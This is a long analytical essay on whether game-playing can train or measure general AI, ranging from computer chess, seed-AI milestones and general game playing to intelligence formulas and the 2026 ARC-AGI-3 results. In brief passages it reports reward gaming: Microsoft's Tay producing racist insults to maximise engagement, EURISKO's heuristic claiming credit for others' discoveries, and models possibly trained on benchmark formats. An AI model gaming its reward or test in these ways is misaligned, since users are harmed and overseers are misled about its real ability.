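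Something like this had already happened to chess researchers. Jonathan Schaeffer, who later led the team that solved checkers, told the 1991 panel that research using chess as a testbed had turned into "computer chess", which was mostly engineering. AI programming languages and AI methods for representing knowledge were too slow, so no competitive program used them. Faster programs won more games, so researchers worked on generating moves 10 per cent faster and neglected harder projects, such as programs that learn.

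Schaeffer also expected the usual methods to fall short of the world champion for a long time, but Deep Blue won six years later. His mistake helps Voss's case, because specialisation got further than one of its critics had expected.

Another panellist, Tony Marsland, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same history. Twenty years of computer chess championships had shown clearly which methods worked, and he wanted other parts of AI, such as theorem proving and translation, to hold contests too. This is a good argument for using competition to compare methods, but a chess championship can only identify the methods that work best at chess.

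In a seed AI, the pressure would act on the code itself. A tic-tac-toe program could do best by shrinking to a list of moves. Similarly, a chess program could win slightly more often by deleting the part that understands its own source code and using the time saved to search for moves.

How much of a disadvantage generality is depends on the contest, however. A specialist is best when everyone knows the game years in advance. If the organisers announce the game an hour before play, a program that can learn quickly should beat one that has only ever trained on chess. A system that is already general could also write itself a chess engine and keep the rest of its abilities, just as people who are slow at arithmetic build calculators. A young seed AI couldn't do this because it is not yet clever enough to write the engine, and it would face the pressure to specialise from the start.

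### What the rules give away

A chess program is given the pieces, the legal moves and the definition of a win, so it never has to work them out. Someone making a kitchen safe for a toddler, by contrast, has to notice that the kettle cord is a hazard, think of moving it and decide when the kitchen is safe enough. If much of the work in real-world tasks is finding the objects, the options and the goal, a program that trains only on games gets very little practice at it.

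*Raising AI* also argues that systems built for one task can work only where the task and its surroundings are well defined at design time. Garry Kasparov later objected on similar grounds to DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. In *Artificial general intelligence is a Rorschach Test*, an account on his website of a panel discussion, he calls it a specialised system working in a "closed system". Others on the panel, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, thought that robots might learn more by moving around in the world.

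The Extropians had read about such a robot in August 2001, when someone forwarded a news report, *ROBOT*, to the list. It contrasted IBM's chess champion, Deep Blue, which relied on elaborate instructions, with a robot that a researcher named Weng taught a few basic skills and then let practise. A trainer would first steer the robot by hand and then let go, like a parent teaching a baby to walk. The contrast is a little unfair as a criticism of games, because it confuses whether a machine plays a game with whether it learns through practice. TD-Gammon also played a game, but it learned most of its skill through practice.

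Goals may be the hardest part to supply outside games. Quanta Magazine (2018) gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 to engage people. According to the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, Tay learned to produce racist insults because they were the best way to maximise engagement. Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day. A chess program that checkmates its opponent has done exactly what its programmers wanted, but engagement, though as easy to count as wins at chess, wasn't quite what Microsoft wanted.

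The best defence of leaving these difficulties out is the traditional argument for games, that a simple domain with a clear score lets researchers see quickly whether an idea works. Wilkins also made this argument to the 1991 panel. Scientists in every field simplify their experiments, and physicists can study balls rolling down a ramp without accounting for wind.

Games also differ in how much information they provide to the program. A program that learns a video game from the screen image has to identify the objects itself, although it still gets a score.

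### What if the rules change?

Most games may also be too easy because their rules stay the same. In *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024) treat this as a large part of why games have failed as a route to general AI. They wrote that programs had mastered chess, Go, poker and a collection of Atari video games, but that general intelligence had not followed.

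Samothrakis and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. **Epistemic** uncertainty is ignorance that practice can remove, such as not knowing how good a move is. **Aleatoric** uncertainty comes from chance, such as the roll of the dice in backgammon, and remains however much one practices. **Knightian** uncertainty, an idea from economics, applies to events that nobody can sensibly assign a probability. Researchers have studied the first two at length in games. Samothrakis and colleagues think the real world is full of the third, and they blame it for slow progress in robotics and self-driving cars.

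They define a game of Knightian uncertainty as one in which four things can change abruptly at any point: the transition function (what each move does to the position), the rewards, the possible actions and the possible observations. In one of their examples, the rook in a chess game suddenly starts to move like a bishop or a king. In another, a program that has learned backgammon must use its remaining pieces to play checkers, which it has never seen.

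Their second explanation for the failure is that neural networks memorise instead of forming ideas they can reuse. To illustrate this, they trained two standard methods, a small neural network and a method based on decision trees, on points that followed a simple pattern, with a wide gap in the data. Both methods had an average squared error of about 0.01 outside the gap. Inside it, the error rose to 0.29 for the neural network and 0.42 for the tree-based method, although a person would probably continue the pattern easily. This shows that the two methods can fail on unfamiliar data, but it is a single curve-fitting exercise that didn't involve a game.

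Samothrakis and colleagues propose a new kind of contest as a remedy. A program would train on ordinary chess, then face variants with shuffled starting positions, different boards or new pieces, and finally play poker or backgammon. It would see only about five to ten demonstrations of each new game. It would have no model with which to simulate the effect of a move before making it, so it couldn't search. They complain that most general game playing contests supply a model, which they think solves a massive part of the problem in advance.

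Some existing games already have changing rules, and they show that the definition needs tightening. In the card game Fluxx, players lay down cards that change how many cards everyone draws, or even what counts as winning. Write *s* for the position and *r* for the rules now in force. Under those rules, a move *a* leads to a new position *s′* with probability

*Pᵣ(s′ | s, a)*

and this function changes whenever *r* does, so Fluxx seems to fit the definition. But a programmer can simply treat the rules as part of the position and write *x* = (*s*, *r*). Then the probability of going from one combined position to the next,

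*P(x′ | x, a)*

never changes, because the deck determines which new rules can appear. A program could learn Fluxx by ordinary practice. What makes a rule change truly unexpected is that the player has no list of the possible changes. Samothrakis and colleagues say this themselves just after their definition, but the definition leaves it out.

Nomic, a game that the philosopher Peter Suber published in 1982, comes closer to what they want. On each turn, a player proposes a change to the rules, in words, and the other players vote on it. No deck limits what a player may propose. But a good player has to understand language and persuade people, so a program would need a lot of general intelligence before it could learn much from the game.

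EURISKO's second *Traveller* win, under new rules, is a weaker test than it may seem, because the rules stayed fixed once the organisers had announced them and Lenat had about a week to run simulations. A program facing the rook that turns into a bishop would not have that time to prepare.

New problems can also come from opponents. *Pick the Bit and Competitive Computing Platform*, a more recent post to the AGI mailing list, proposes a competitive game as a benchmark for general AI because its "meta-game", the players' shifting strategies against one another, keeps evolving. Its software was an unfinished proof of concept. The idea is sound but limited, since a poker player who meets a new style of bluffing has to adapt even though the rules are the same, but doesn't have to work out what a card is.

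So fixed rules are a feature of the games AI researchers mostly chose, and researchers could choose others. Fixed rules are also a doubtful explanation for the failure. Samothrakis and colleagues say that language models drew researchers away from games, and those models learned from huge but fixed collections of text. If training on something fixed ruled out general ability, it should have held language models back too. Variety may matter more than change, because a large collection of text covers far more subjects than chess does. The paper's complaint that language models fail at addition and reasoning is now out of date.

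### Intelligence as many parts that need each other

Several of these replies assume that a program can learn one part of intelligence from games and get the rest elsewhere. Yudkowsky's account of intelligence in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* makes that less plausible. He argued that a mind is a system of many subsystems that depend on one another, and that some of them do internal jobs and are not skills for dealing with the world. He compared them to the heart, which is not an organ for chasing prey but supplies oxygen, so a person without one would die rather than just hunt slightly worse.

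He arranged the parts of a mind in five levels, each built on the one below:

1. Code, the program's basic instructions.
2. Sensory modalities, systems such as vision that handle one kind of perception.
3. Concepts, which the mind forms from what it perceives.
4. Thoughts, which combine concepts roughly as a sentence combines words.
5. Deliberation, a sequence of thoughts that works towards something, such as a plan.

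Yudkowsky blamed AI's past failures on "physics envy", the hope that a single simple principle would explain intelligence. He thought search trees and neural networks had become popular because each is useful alone, without memory or vision. He granted that people could train a neural network on all sorts of problems, given enough computing power. But he considered this "genericity", which is not the same as generality. People can apply a tool to many problems without the tool itself having general intelligence.

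This view gives another reason to distrust wins as a guide. In Yudkowsky's hypothetical example, an eye needs five genes (for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve), and each occurs independently in 20 per cent of a population. The chance of being born with a complete eye is then 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125. Natural selection can therefore build a complicated organ only if each new part is useful as soon as it appears. A program that keeps only rewrites that win more games has the same limitation, so it will discard a memory system that helps only after three other parts are in place. Human designers can plan ahead and add all four parts at once, and Yudkowsky expected them to.

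He himself supplies most of the obvious reply, which is that natural selection produced human intelligence even though it had no foresight and selected only for reproduction. A crude measure of success can evidently produce a mind, given enough time and a rich enough world. But our ancestors had to predict the weather, make tools and guess what other people were thinking, and a chess program doesn't have to do any of these things.

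Later research has also undermined his contempt for simple methods. Even Samothrakis and colleagues, who don't favor language models, admitted in 2024 that it was hard to argue for any path to general AI without huge amounts of data and computing. Neural networks with enough of both have achieved much more than he expected of a "generic" tool. This weakens his case against games, but it doesn't show that games are useful for training, because most of the data was text.

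### When the AI learns tic-tac-toe

Yudkowsky had described how he would build such a mind in *Milestones for GISAI*, a post to the SL4 list in August 2001. GISAI stands for *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, his design document. At the first milestone, each part works in isolation. At the second, all the parts work together to produce one "choreographed" thought. The programmers choose the thought in advance and debug the system until it appears, but they may not write special code for it, because the machinery has to be general from the beginning.

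Development then splits into three tracks, which he numbered 3 to 5.

| Track | Early milestones | Later milestones |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Symbols | 3a: programmers write a symbol such as "three billiard balls" by hand. 3b: the AI handles "three sets of four billiard balls" and other ways of perceiving number. 3c: programmers write a symbol for "number". | 3d: programmers delete "three" and the AI forms it again, first with their guidance (3d1), then without it in a model world where the symbol is useful (3d2). 3e: the AI forms "number" itself. |
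| 4. Thoughts | 4a: the AI has several ready-made thought structures with blanks to fill in. | 4b: it has enough structures for very simple plans and descriptions. 4c: it can combine symbols as freely as words in a sentence. |
| 5. Deliberation | 5a: one planned thought is triggered and changes what the AI is imagining. | 5b: a planned sequence of thoughts occurs. 5c: real sequences of thoughts occur. |

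Yudkowsky guessed that the AI could learn tic-tac-toe at 5c+4a+3b if things went well, or at 5c+4b+3d2 otherwise. In the optimistic case, the AI would have real trains of thought, but it would build them from a few structures and symbols that its programmers had written. One structure might be "if my opponent plays in ___, I must play in ___". In the other case, it would need more structures and the ability to form a simple symbol without help.

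Tic-tac-toe thus comes quite early in the plan, long before the AI forms its own idea of number or rewrites itself in machine code. The AI can learn the game because the programmers have already built the general machinery of symbols, thoughts and deliberation. Nothing in the plan suggests that playing tic-tac-toe would create that machinery. The plan does include other kinds of practice, which don't require an opponent. At 3d2 the AI forms a symbol because its model world makes the symbol useful, and in the background its heuristics improve one another as EURISKO's did.

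The milestone would be easy to fake, because the program with a table of values can learn tic-tac-toe with only a few lines of code and no symbols, thoughts or deliberation in Yudkowsky's sense. Anyone checking the AI's progress would have to look at how it learned the game, since its results would look the same as the program's.

Yudkowsky was also less certain about his plan than its numbered milestones suggest. He believed he knew enough to set off rapid self-improvement, but he did not know whether all of it was necessary. He wrote that even if people need a certain ability to be intelligent, an AI with other advantages might manage without it. If so, a program might become intelligent by a route that his milestones leave out, and he had no proof that games could not be part of it.

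## Can playing many games measure general intelligence?

A few lines of code can pass Yudkowsky's tic-tac-toe milestone because the programmer knows which game the program will play. In general game playing, the programmer doesn't know the game in advance. The program receives the rules, or has to discover them, only when play begins, so the program itself has to adapt. Researchers proposed general game playing to address the narrowness of machines like Deep Blue. They hoped that a program could do well at many unfamiliar games only if it had some general intelligence of its own.

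### Rules that arrive with the game

Barney Pell introduced the idea of a general game-playing competition in his doctoral research at Cambridge. He also wrote METAGAMER, the first program to play both existing and new chess-like games without human help. In the summer of 2005 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held an open competition of this kind, with a prize of $10,000.

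A central computer ran the matches. At the start, it sent each program its side, the rules and two time limits. In a sample match of tic-tac-toe, the limits were 90 seconds to study the rules and 30 seconds for each move. After every turn, the computer sent out all the players' moves, and it chose an arbitrary legal move for any program that missed the deadline.

The message did not include the game's name. The rules came in Game Description Language (GDL), a notation based on formal logic. For tic-tac-toe, they cover the empty starting board, the legal moves, the effect of each move, when the game ends, and the value of each result from 0 to 100. For example, a player may mark a blank cell on their turn. The description contains no advice, so a program has to work out for itself that a fork is useful.

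Most games are too large to search to the end, so a program needs some way to judge unfinished positions. Deep Blue's programmers supplied one for chess, but each program in the AAAI competition had to find its own within the time limit. The planned games ranged from single-player mazes to games with both partners and opponents.

The winner in 2005, Jim Clune's Cluneplayer, searched the rules for quantities that seemed important, such as the number of available moves, and combined them into a formula for judging positions. A simpler method took over in 2007, when Reykjavik University's CadiaPlayer won. It played many partly random games from the current position to the end and favoured the moves with the best average result. This works in any game that a program can simulate, even without a formula for judging positions.

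The competition meets Goertzel's objection within a single match, but the programmers still knew that every game would come in GDL, and they could use one technique, random play, for all of them. In Yudkowsky's terms, CadiaPlayer had genericity rather than generality. It could move from chess to a newly invented board game in minutes, but only if somebody had first written the new game's rules in logic. In 2005, GDL was also limited to games in which every player sees the whole position, which ruled out poker.

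### One score for every possible task

A competition with several games also needs a way to combine the results, and in a weighted total somebody has to choose the tasks and the weights. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure, "universal intelligence", that was supposed to avoid this choice. It covers every task that a computer could run and gives simpler tasks more weight. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, summarise it in one formula:

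Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*μ*, *π*)

Here *π* is the agent and *μ* is an environment, which includes the rules of the task, the rewards and any opponents. *V*(*μ*, *π*) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that fully describes the environment. The sum runs over all computable environments.

Suppose an environment has two buttons. If the left one always gives the reward, the description is very short. If the rewarded button changes according to a long, irregular list, the description has to include the list. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so the second environment counts for far less. The weights cannot all be equal, because equal positive weights on infinitely many environments would not add up to a finite total.

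The formula can rank anything from an agent that acts at random to one far beyond human ability. But nobody can use it directly, because *K* is incomputable. No general procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. The formula also ignores time, so an agent that needs a billion years for each move would get the same score as one that makes the same moves immediately.

### A version for games

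Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber wanted a test that people could run, so they replaced "all environments" with games. They required every game to end eventually, have a bounded score, and exchange strings of symbols with the agent. They preferred games to problems such as theorem proving partly because a beginner can make some progress in most games and an expert can still improve. If every problem in a test is either trivial or hopeless, agents of middling ability all get the same score.

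Their measure of complexity is one that a computer can calculate:

*K*(*μ*) = *l*(*μ*) + log *τ*(*μ*)

*l* is the length of the game's description in some chosen language, whether or not a shorter one exists, and *τ* is the expected computing time for one play of the game. With logarithms to base 2, doubling the computing time reduces a game's weight as much as adding one bit to its description. If the game comes with a fixed opponent, such as Deep Blue, the opponent's code and computing time count as well.

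The agent has limited time for each game. It starts by learning, decides when to switch to evaluation, and can't switch back. Its score is the average over the games it completes during evaluation.

Each part of this arrangement closes a loophole. If the test added up rewards, an agent could score well by playing thousands of careless games quickly. If it rewarded improvement, an agent could lose on purpose at the beginning. If every attempt counted, an agent would avoid experiments it might learn from. The arrangement also allows comparisons between very different agents. One that reasons from the start can skip the learning phase, while one that evolves its strategy can spend most of its time on quick practice games.

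Finally, the tester doesn't need to run every game. A computer can draw games at random, with probability proportional to 2^(−*K*), and average the agent's scores. The draw already favours simple games, so the average needs no further weights. The tester can stop at any point, though a longer test gives a more accurate estimate.

### How much depends on the language

To see what the weights do, suppose there are only three games, with descriptions of 3, 5 and 8 bits. Real descriptions are much longer, but the arithmetic is the same. A specialist plays the first game perfectly and scores 0 on the others. A generalist scores 0.6 on all three.

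| Game | Length | Weight | Specialist's score | Generalist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 1/8 = 0.125 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 5 bits | 1/32 ≈ 0.031 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 8 bits | 1/256 ≈ 0.004 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.125 | 0.096 |

The specialist wins, although it is useless at two of the three games. Sampling games gives the same ranking. In 100 random draws, game A would come up about 78 times, B about 20 and C about twice, so the specialist would average roughly 0.78 and the generalist 0.6.

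Now suppose another language needs 5 bits to describe game A, only two more than before, and the same number as before for the others. The specialist's total falls to about 0.031 and the generalist's to about 0.040. The generalist now ranks higher, though neither player has changed.

Real languages differ by far more than two bits. Schaul and colleagues point out that the sample definition of tic-tac-toe takes two pages in GDL but six lines in Ludi, a language designed for board games. In ordinary text, each extra letter usually takes eight bits, which divides a game's weight by 256.

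Legg and Hutter's original version is partly protected against this. Switching between two general-purpose programming languages can change the length of the shortest description by at most the length of a program that translates between them. But a translator may be thousands of bits long, so this limit is little help in comparing two actual agents.

Schaul and colleagues justify giving simple games extra weight by arguing that complex games are far more numerous and together count for a lot. In the example, this holds if the language can describe enough games. If 32 different eight-bit games replace the single one and the scores stay the same, the specialist still gets 0.125 but the generalist gets about 0.169. However, the number of games at each length also depends on the language, so whoever designs the language indirectly chooses the weights, which the formula was supposed to avoid.

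They want a language that can express many kinds of game concisely, with as few trivial or impossible games as possible, and they acknowledge that these aims conflict. They suggest several competitions with different languages instead of a single official test.

They also answer the objection that most randomly generated games would be worthless. Every agent will fail at the impossible ones, and every competent agent will learn the trivial ones, so the interesting games will determine the ranking. This is right about the ranking, but if only one random game in a hundred distinguishes between two agents, the tester has to run about a hundred times as many games as if they all did.

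They also criticised the 2005 competition for giving each program a complete description of the game, which favoured reasoning over learning. They proposed that agents should explore a game by playing it, without seeing the rules. *Game Intelligence* (2023) instead includes a reference machine's assessment of a player's actions in the score. This should extract more information from each game, but it requires a reference machine that assesses moves well, which is hard to find for a game nobody has played before.

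### ARC-AGI-3 and games without instructions

A current test, ARC-AGI-3, does leave out the rules. It comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, founded by the AI researchers François Chollet and Mike Knoop. The foundation's tests go back to a 2019 paper that defined general intelligence as how efficiently a system learns skills, so learning chess quickly counts for more than playing it well.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a collection of small video games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, has at most five keys and an undo key, and can click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, so a program trained on most of the internet should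 get little help from that training.

An ARC-AGI-3 player has to discover the goal, so the test covers part of what critics thought games leave out. It is less informative about competitive games, because the player solves puzzles rather than competing against a rival. Designers made the games by hand, which avoids the worthless games that random generation can produce but makes the test depend on the designers' taste.

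The designers tried to make each game different from the others and from existing video games. To check this, they looked for one program that could solve two games and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. If they found one, the games were probably too similar.

This check is easy to pass. Suppose the shortest solution to each of two games takes 200 lines, and 180 of those lines could serve for both. A joint program would need about 220 lines, which is only 45 per cent shorter than 400, so the pair would pass. The check can detect near-copies, but passing it doesn't show that the two games require different abilities.

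The score depends on how many actions a program takes. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level as

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and the program needs 20, the program gets 0.25. If it needs 100, it gets 0.01. The human figure at launch was that of the second-best of ten first-time players, and later levels counted for more. Thinking is free, since only actions that affect the game count.

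### From under 1 per cent to 100

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best leading model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 still scored only 0.43 per cent. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 per cent, nearly four times the previous record, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

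Results since then depend heavily on how a model keeps track of what it has done. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup uses a "provider adapter", which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported an early case in which OpenAI ran its own model with similar settings. ARC Prize later tested both setups itself, first in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results ARC Prize released on 4 December.

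| Model | Standard setup | With retained reasoning | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup with 81.2 per cent. ARC Prize's *Results* lists it at 97.72 per cent and Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 per cent, apparently in their more favourable setups. Tufa Labs won a separate contest for open-source systems that run offline, with 72.56 per cent.

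The objection about whose intelligence a score measures applies only weakly to the adapter. Chollet ruled out software built for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer, which contain no knowledge of the games. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used hand-built software of the kind he ruled out. It scored 97.1 per cent on a game the software's developers knew and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one, so most of the skill evidently belonged to the developers. The perfect score in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* calls for the same caution, because the system that achieved it played the public games, which anyone can study in advance.

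GPT-6 Astra's results also suggest that memory was its main difficulty in the standard setup. It scored at least 96.7 per cent with the adapter at every level of reasoning effort, including none, but between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent without it. It could evidently work out the rules but often forgot them. A person who forgot their train of thought after every move would struggle too. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future general intelligence should manage with notes alone.

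A low score can therefore mislead as much as a high one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. Judging the model's general intelligence by its score of 7.8 per cent would have badly underestimated it.

### What the high scores are evidence for

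GPT-6 Astra's performance is strong evidence that a program can learn new games from very little experience. With the adapter and maximum effort, it took fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The people were members of the public who were not selected for puzzle skill, and the median is an easier standard than the second-best player of ten. Even so, ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines, and on these games it no longer does.

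When Astra could write and run code, it built tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. Deep Blue's designers built its specialised machinery, but Astra made its own, so specialised play is not always a sign of narrowness.

The results show less clearly how far the ability extends, because the games may be new but similar in kind to puzzles the models have already seen. Once the format was public, developers could have trained their models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. The foundation believes this happened, intentionally or not, with its two earlier tests, which used still pictures. In one check, Google's Gemini 3 referred to colours by the numbers those tests use, although nothing in its instructions mentioned the tests or the numbering.

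Some evidence suggests that ARC-AGI-3 has the same problem. Guanghan Ning, who runs a private benchmark of puzzle games called Witness, found that Claude Opus 5 had improved much less on it than on ARC-AGI-3. The model stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. According to The Decoder, Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on that type of game, though the benchmark can't identify what Anthropic trained the model on. This is one small private test, and other models have since overtaken Opus 5. Settling the question for newer models would require testing them on games whose format their developers had never seen.

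ARC-AGI-3 measures how much experience an agent needs, which matters a great deal for a robot that can break things, but not how much computing the agent needs to use that experience. This also limits the comparison with people. A full run of GPT-6 Astra with the adapter cost about $19,000, while human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus bonuses. Schaul and colleagues' time budget would penalise an agent that thought for a week before each move, but ARC-AGI-3 does not.

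The games also have fixed, predictable mechanics and definite endings. ARC Prize gives this as one reason not to call Astra a general intelligence. It plans a successor test, ARC-AGI-4, for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. A new test is needed anyway because a model has reached 100 per cent on the current one.

### Game Arena and ranking by wins

A test in which programs play each other doesn't run out in this way, because the opponents improve too. Kaggle, a Google subsidiary, runs one called Game Arena. Mint's *How playing Pokémon became the ultimate test of AI’s intelligence* reports that OpenAI's o3 won the arena's first event, a chess tournament in August 2025. In February 2026, Kaggle and Google DeepMind added poker and Werewolf, a conversation game in which players with secret roles try to deceive or expose one another. According to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate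 new AI rankings for strategic board games*, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash then held the top places in all three games.

These games cover much that ARC-AGI-3 leaves out, including bluffing, chance and persuasion. The same models led in all three, which is some evidence of generality, since a system built only for chess could not play Werewolf. But all three games are familiar. People have written about chess and poker for centuries, and language models are trained on such writing, so a good result may depend heavily on what a model learned from it.

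A ranking also can't show how good the leader is in absolute terms. The best of a group of language models may still be a weak chess player, and it may fall in the ranking because another model has improved. The February standings are already out of date, as Google and its rivals have all released stronger models since. Google also has an interest in the outcome. A win at chess is hard to fake, but Google helps choose the games, and a different selection might have put another developer's models on top.

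*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) addresses several of these problems with a system for continuously testing language models on ten games, including board games, games with hidden information, and games that depend on conversation. Testing every pair of models would take a large number of matches, since 20 models form 190 pairs and each pair has to play every game many times. Lanctot's scheduler concentrates on the pairs whose relative strength is still uncertain, which saved about 62 per cent of the matches.

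To combine the results, Lanctot uses a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player *i* a strength *sᵢ* and estimates its chance of beating player *j* as

*sᵢ* / (*sᵢ* + *sⱼ*)

A player of strength 3 should beat a player of strength 1 in three matches out of four. Lanctot balances the games so that those with many quick matches don't dominate the ranking. In the example with three games, the generalist would rank above the specialist because it scores better in two of them and the length of the descriptions no longer matters.

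A single strength for each player still cannot describe a cycle in which A usually beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, as happened with some of EURISKO's fleets. Equal weights are also fair only if the selection of games is fair. If the tester added five more board games, models that are good at board games would rise in the ranking without having improved. Lanctot therefore gives each game a profile of the skills it requires, so that anyone can see which abilities the suite covers and neglects. That makes the selection easier to criticise, though people still have to decide which skills belong in the profile.

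## Would its own code, or a simulated world, teach it more?

A varied set of games can test a program well and still be poor practice, if what the program learns from playing doesn't help it improve itself. Programming has an advantage because a program that gets better at writing code should also get better at rewriting its own. Yudkowsky wanted a seed AI to practise mainly on its own code. Goertzel preferred a simulated world in which a human teacher plays with the AI, much as a parent plays with a toddler.

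### Is it circular to practise on your own code?

In June 1999 a programmer on the Extropians list asked what kind of environment Yudkowsky's AI would live in. O'Regan (1999), in *Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, suggested either a simple artificial space, perhaps a flat one with a few things to interact with, or full three-dimensional vision and natural language from the start. Yudkowsky chose neither. He agreed that an AI needs something to perceive, or its thoughts will have no content, but he thought it already had this in code, which he considered the most elegant and complex domain people had ever found.

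Four weeks later O'Regan objected. He accepted that the AI's code had to be the core of its environment. But the AI needs a definition of "optimal" to optimise anything, and he thought that definition had to come from outside the code. Optimising code to get better at optimising code seemed to him circular and empty. He suggested starting the AI in a minimal simulated world that included its own code, expanding the world as the AI got used to it, and eventually connecting it to the internet.

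Yudkowsky replied that the idea sounds circular only if you think of self-optimisation as a single ability. His AI would have many parts, including one for analysing causes, one for combining elements of a design, and a large stock of heuristics. Each optimisation problem would break up into subproblems that use different parts, so the AI could see how well each part was doing and improve it separately. His example was EURISKO, whose heuristics were applied to each other. Applying "examine nearby cases" to "investigate extreme cases" gives "investigate cases close to extremes", a specific and useful new heuristic.

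Yudkowsky concluded that other kinds of problem, which would include games, could help the AI but were not "necessary". Other environments could supply analogies and intermediate steps towards ideas that were otherwise hard to reach, just as programmers benefit from learning languages they will never use.

Christopher Maloney, another reader, asked whether everything people have ever done would then count as a subproblem of advancing to the next level. His question wasn't really an objection, but it led Yudkowsky to state his argument more clearly. He used "subproblems" to mean different kinds of thinking, like the specialties in a corporation, rather than steps towards a goal. The AI can use all its abilities together to improve any one of them.

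### Does variety keep the improvement going?

Yudkowsky's reply shows that self-improvement can begin. Whether it continues depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

Suppose an AI has one part that finds bugs in code and another that writes fixes, and a gain of 10 points in either part produces a gain of 6 in the other. An initial gain of 10 then leads to further gains of 6, 3.6, 2.16 and so on, and the total approaches 25. If a third part tests the fixes, and each part helps the other two at the same rate, the initial gain of 10 produces 6 points in each of the other parts, or 12 in all. The next round produces 14.4, so the gains now grow each round instead of shrinking.

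In general, if there are *n* parts and each passes on a fraction *r* of its gain to every other part, each round's total gain is *r*(*n* − 1) times the one before. Improvement keeps growing if

*r*(*n* − 1) > 1

So Yudkowsky was right that having several different parts can matter. But his argument gives no reason to expect any particular value of *r*, and *r* will probably fall as the AI uses up the easy improvements. If it drops from 0.6 to 0.4 in the three-part example, each round brings only 80 per cent of the previous gain, so the gains shrink towards zero.

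He also didn't fully answer O'Regan's point about the definition of "optimal". EURISKO is an awkward example for him because he said its heuristics avoided sterility partly by working on all sorts of other problems, but then said an AI wouldn't need other problems. The EURISKO heuristic that claimed credit for other heuristics' discoveries shows the danger of keeping the standard inside the program.

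A program can also practise on code other than its own, a middle position that neither O'Regan nor Yudkowsky discussed. If it writes a routine to sort a list, the computer can run the routine and check whether the list is in order. This gives the program the outside standard O'Regan wanted, in the domain Yudkowsky thought best.

### A playmate in a simulated world

By early 2007 Goertzel's company, Novamente, was building something close to O'Regan's simulated world. It was called AGISim, and it was a three-dimensional world made with an open-source video-game engine. In a talk, Goertzel (2007) explained that the AI controls one humanoid figure and a human teacher controls another. They can chat in a window, and the AI can walk around and pick things up.

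The AI learned simple lessons: how to play fetch and tag, find objects and recognise them by name. In another exercise, the teacher hid an object to see whether the AI remembered that it still existed, a test of what the psychologist Jean Piaget called object permanence. Goertzel wanted an "artificial baby" that would learn everything it needed from its own experience and its teacher. He used a simulation instead of a robot mostly because it cost less and suited a team spread over several places.

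The long-term goal was an artificial scientist that could read huge amounts of data and make discoveries with human colleagues. In *Virtual Easter Egg Hunting*, Goertzel acknowledged that children's games look extremely far from this. He hypothesized that science needs no mental machinery beyond what it takes to hunt for Easter eggs well. An egg hunter has to see, move about, guess what other people are thinking and have some idea of itself, all at once. Goertzel thought general intelligence would come only from parts designed to work together.

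This is a reason to prefer a playground to a chess tournament, since a chess program can win without seeing, moving or having any idea of itself. It isn't a reason to avoid competition, because even a bad player can learn a lot about chasing, dodging and other people from a competitive game like tag.

Goertzel's evidence for the hypothesis was thin. In 2007 the system was about 40 per cent complete, its figure walked awkwardly, and the team had done little work on language. It couldn't yet manage the more social kinds of egg hunting, so his paper mostly describes what he expected the finished system to do. Language models have since done original mathematics by another route. The one that solved the cycle double cover conjecture had no virtual childhood, so that kind of work evidently doesn't require one. We can't tell from this whether Goertzel's route would also have worked.

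A human teacher is also slow. If a game of fetch lasts a minute, the teacher would need nearly four months of full-time work to play 19,000 games with each of two versions, enough to detect a one-point improvement. But unlike a fixed opponent, a good teacher can notice what the pupil is ready to learn and choose the next task accordingly.

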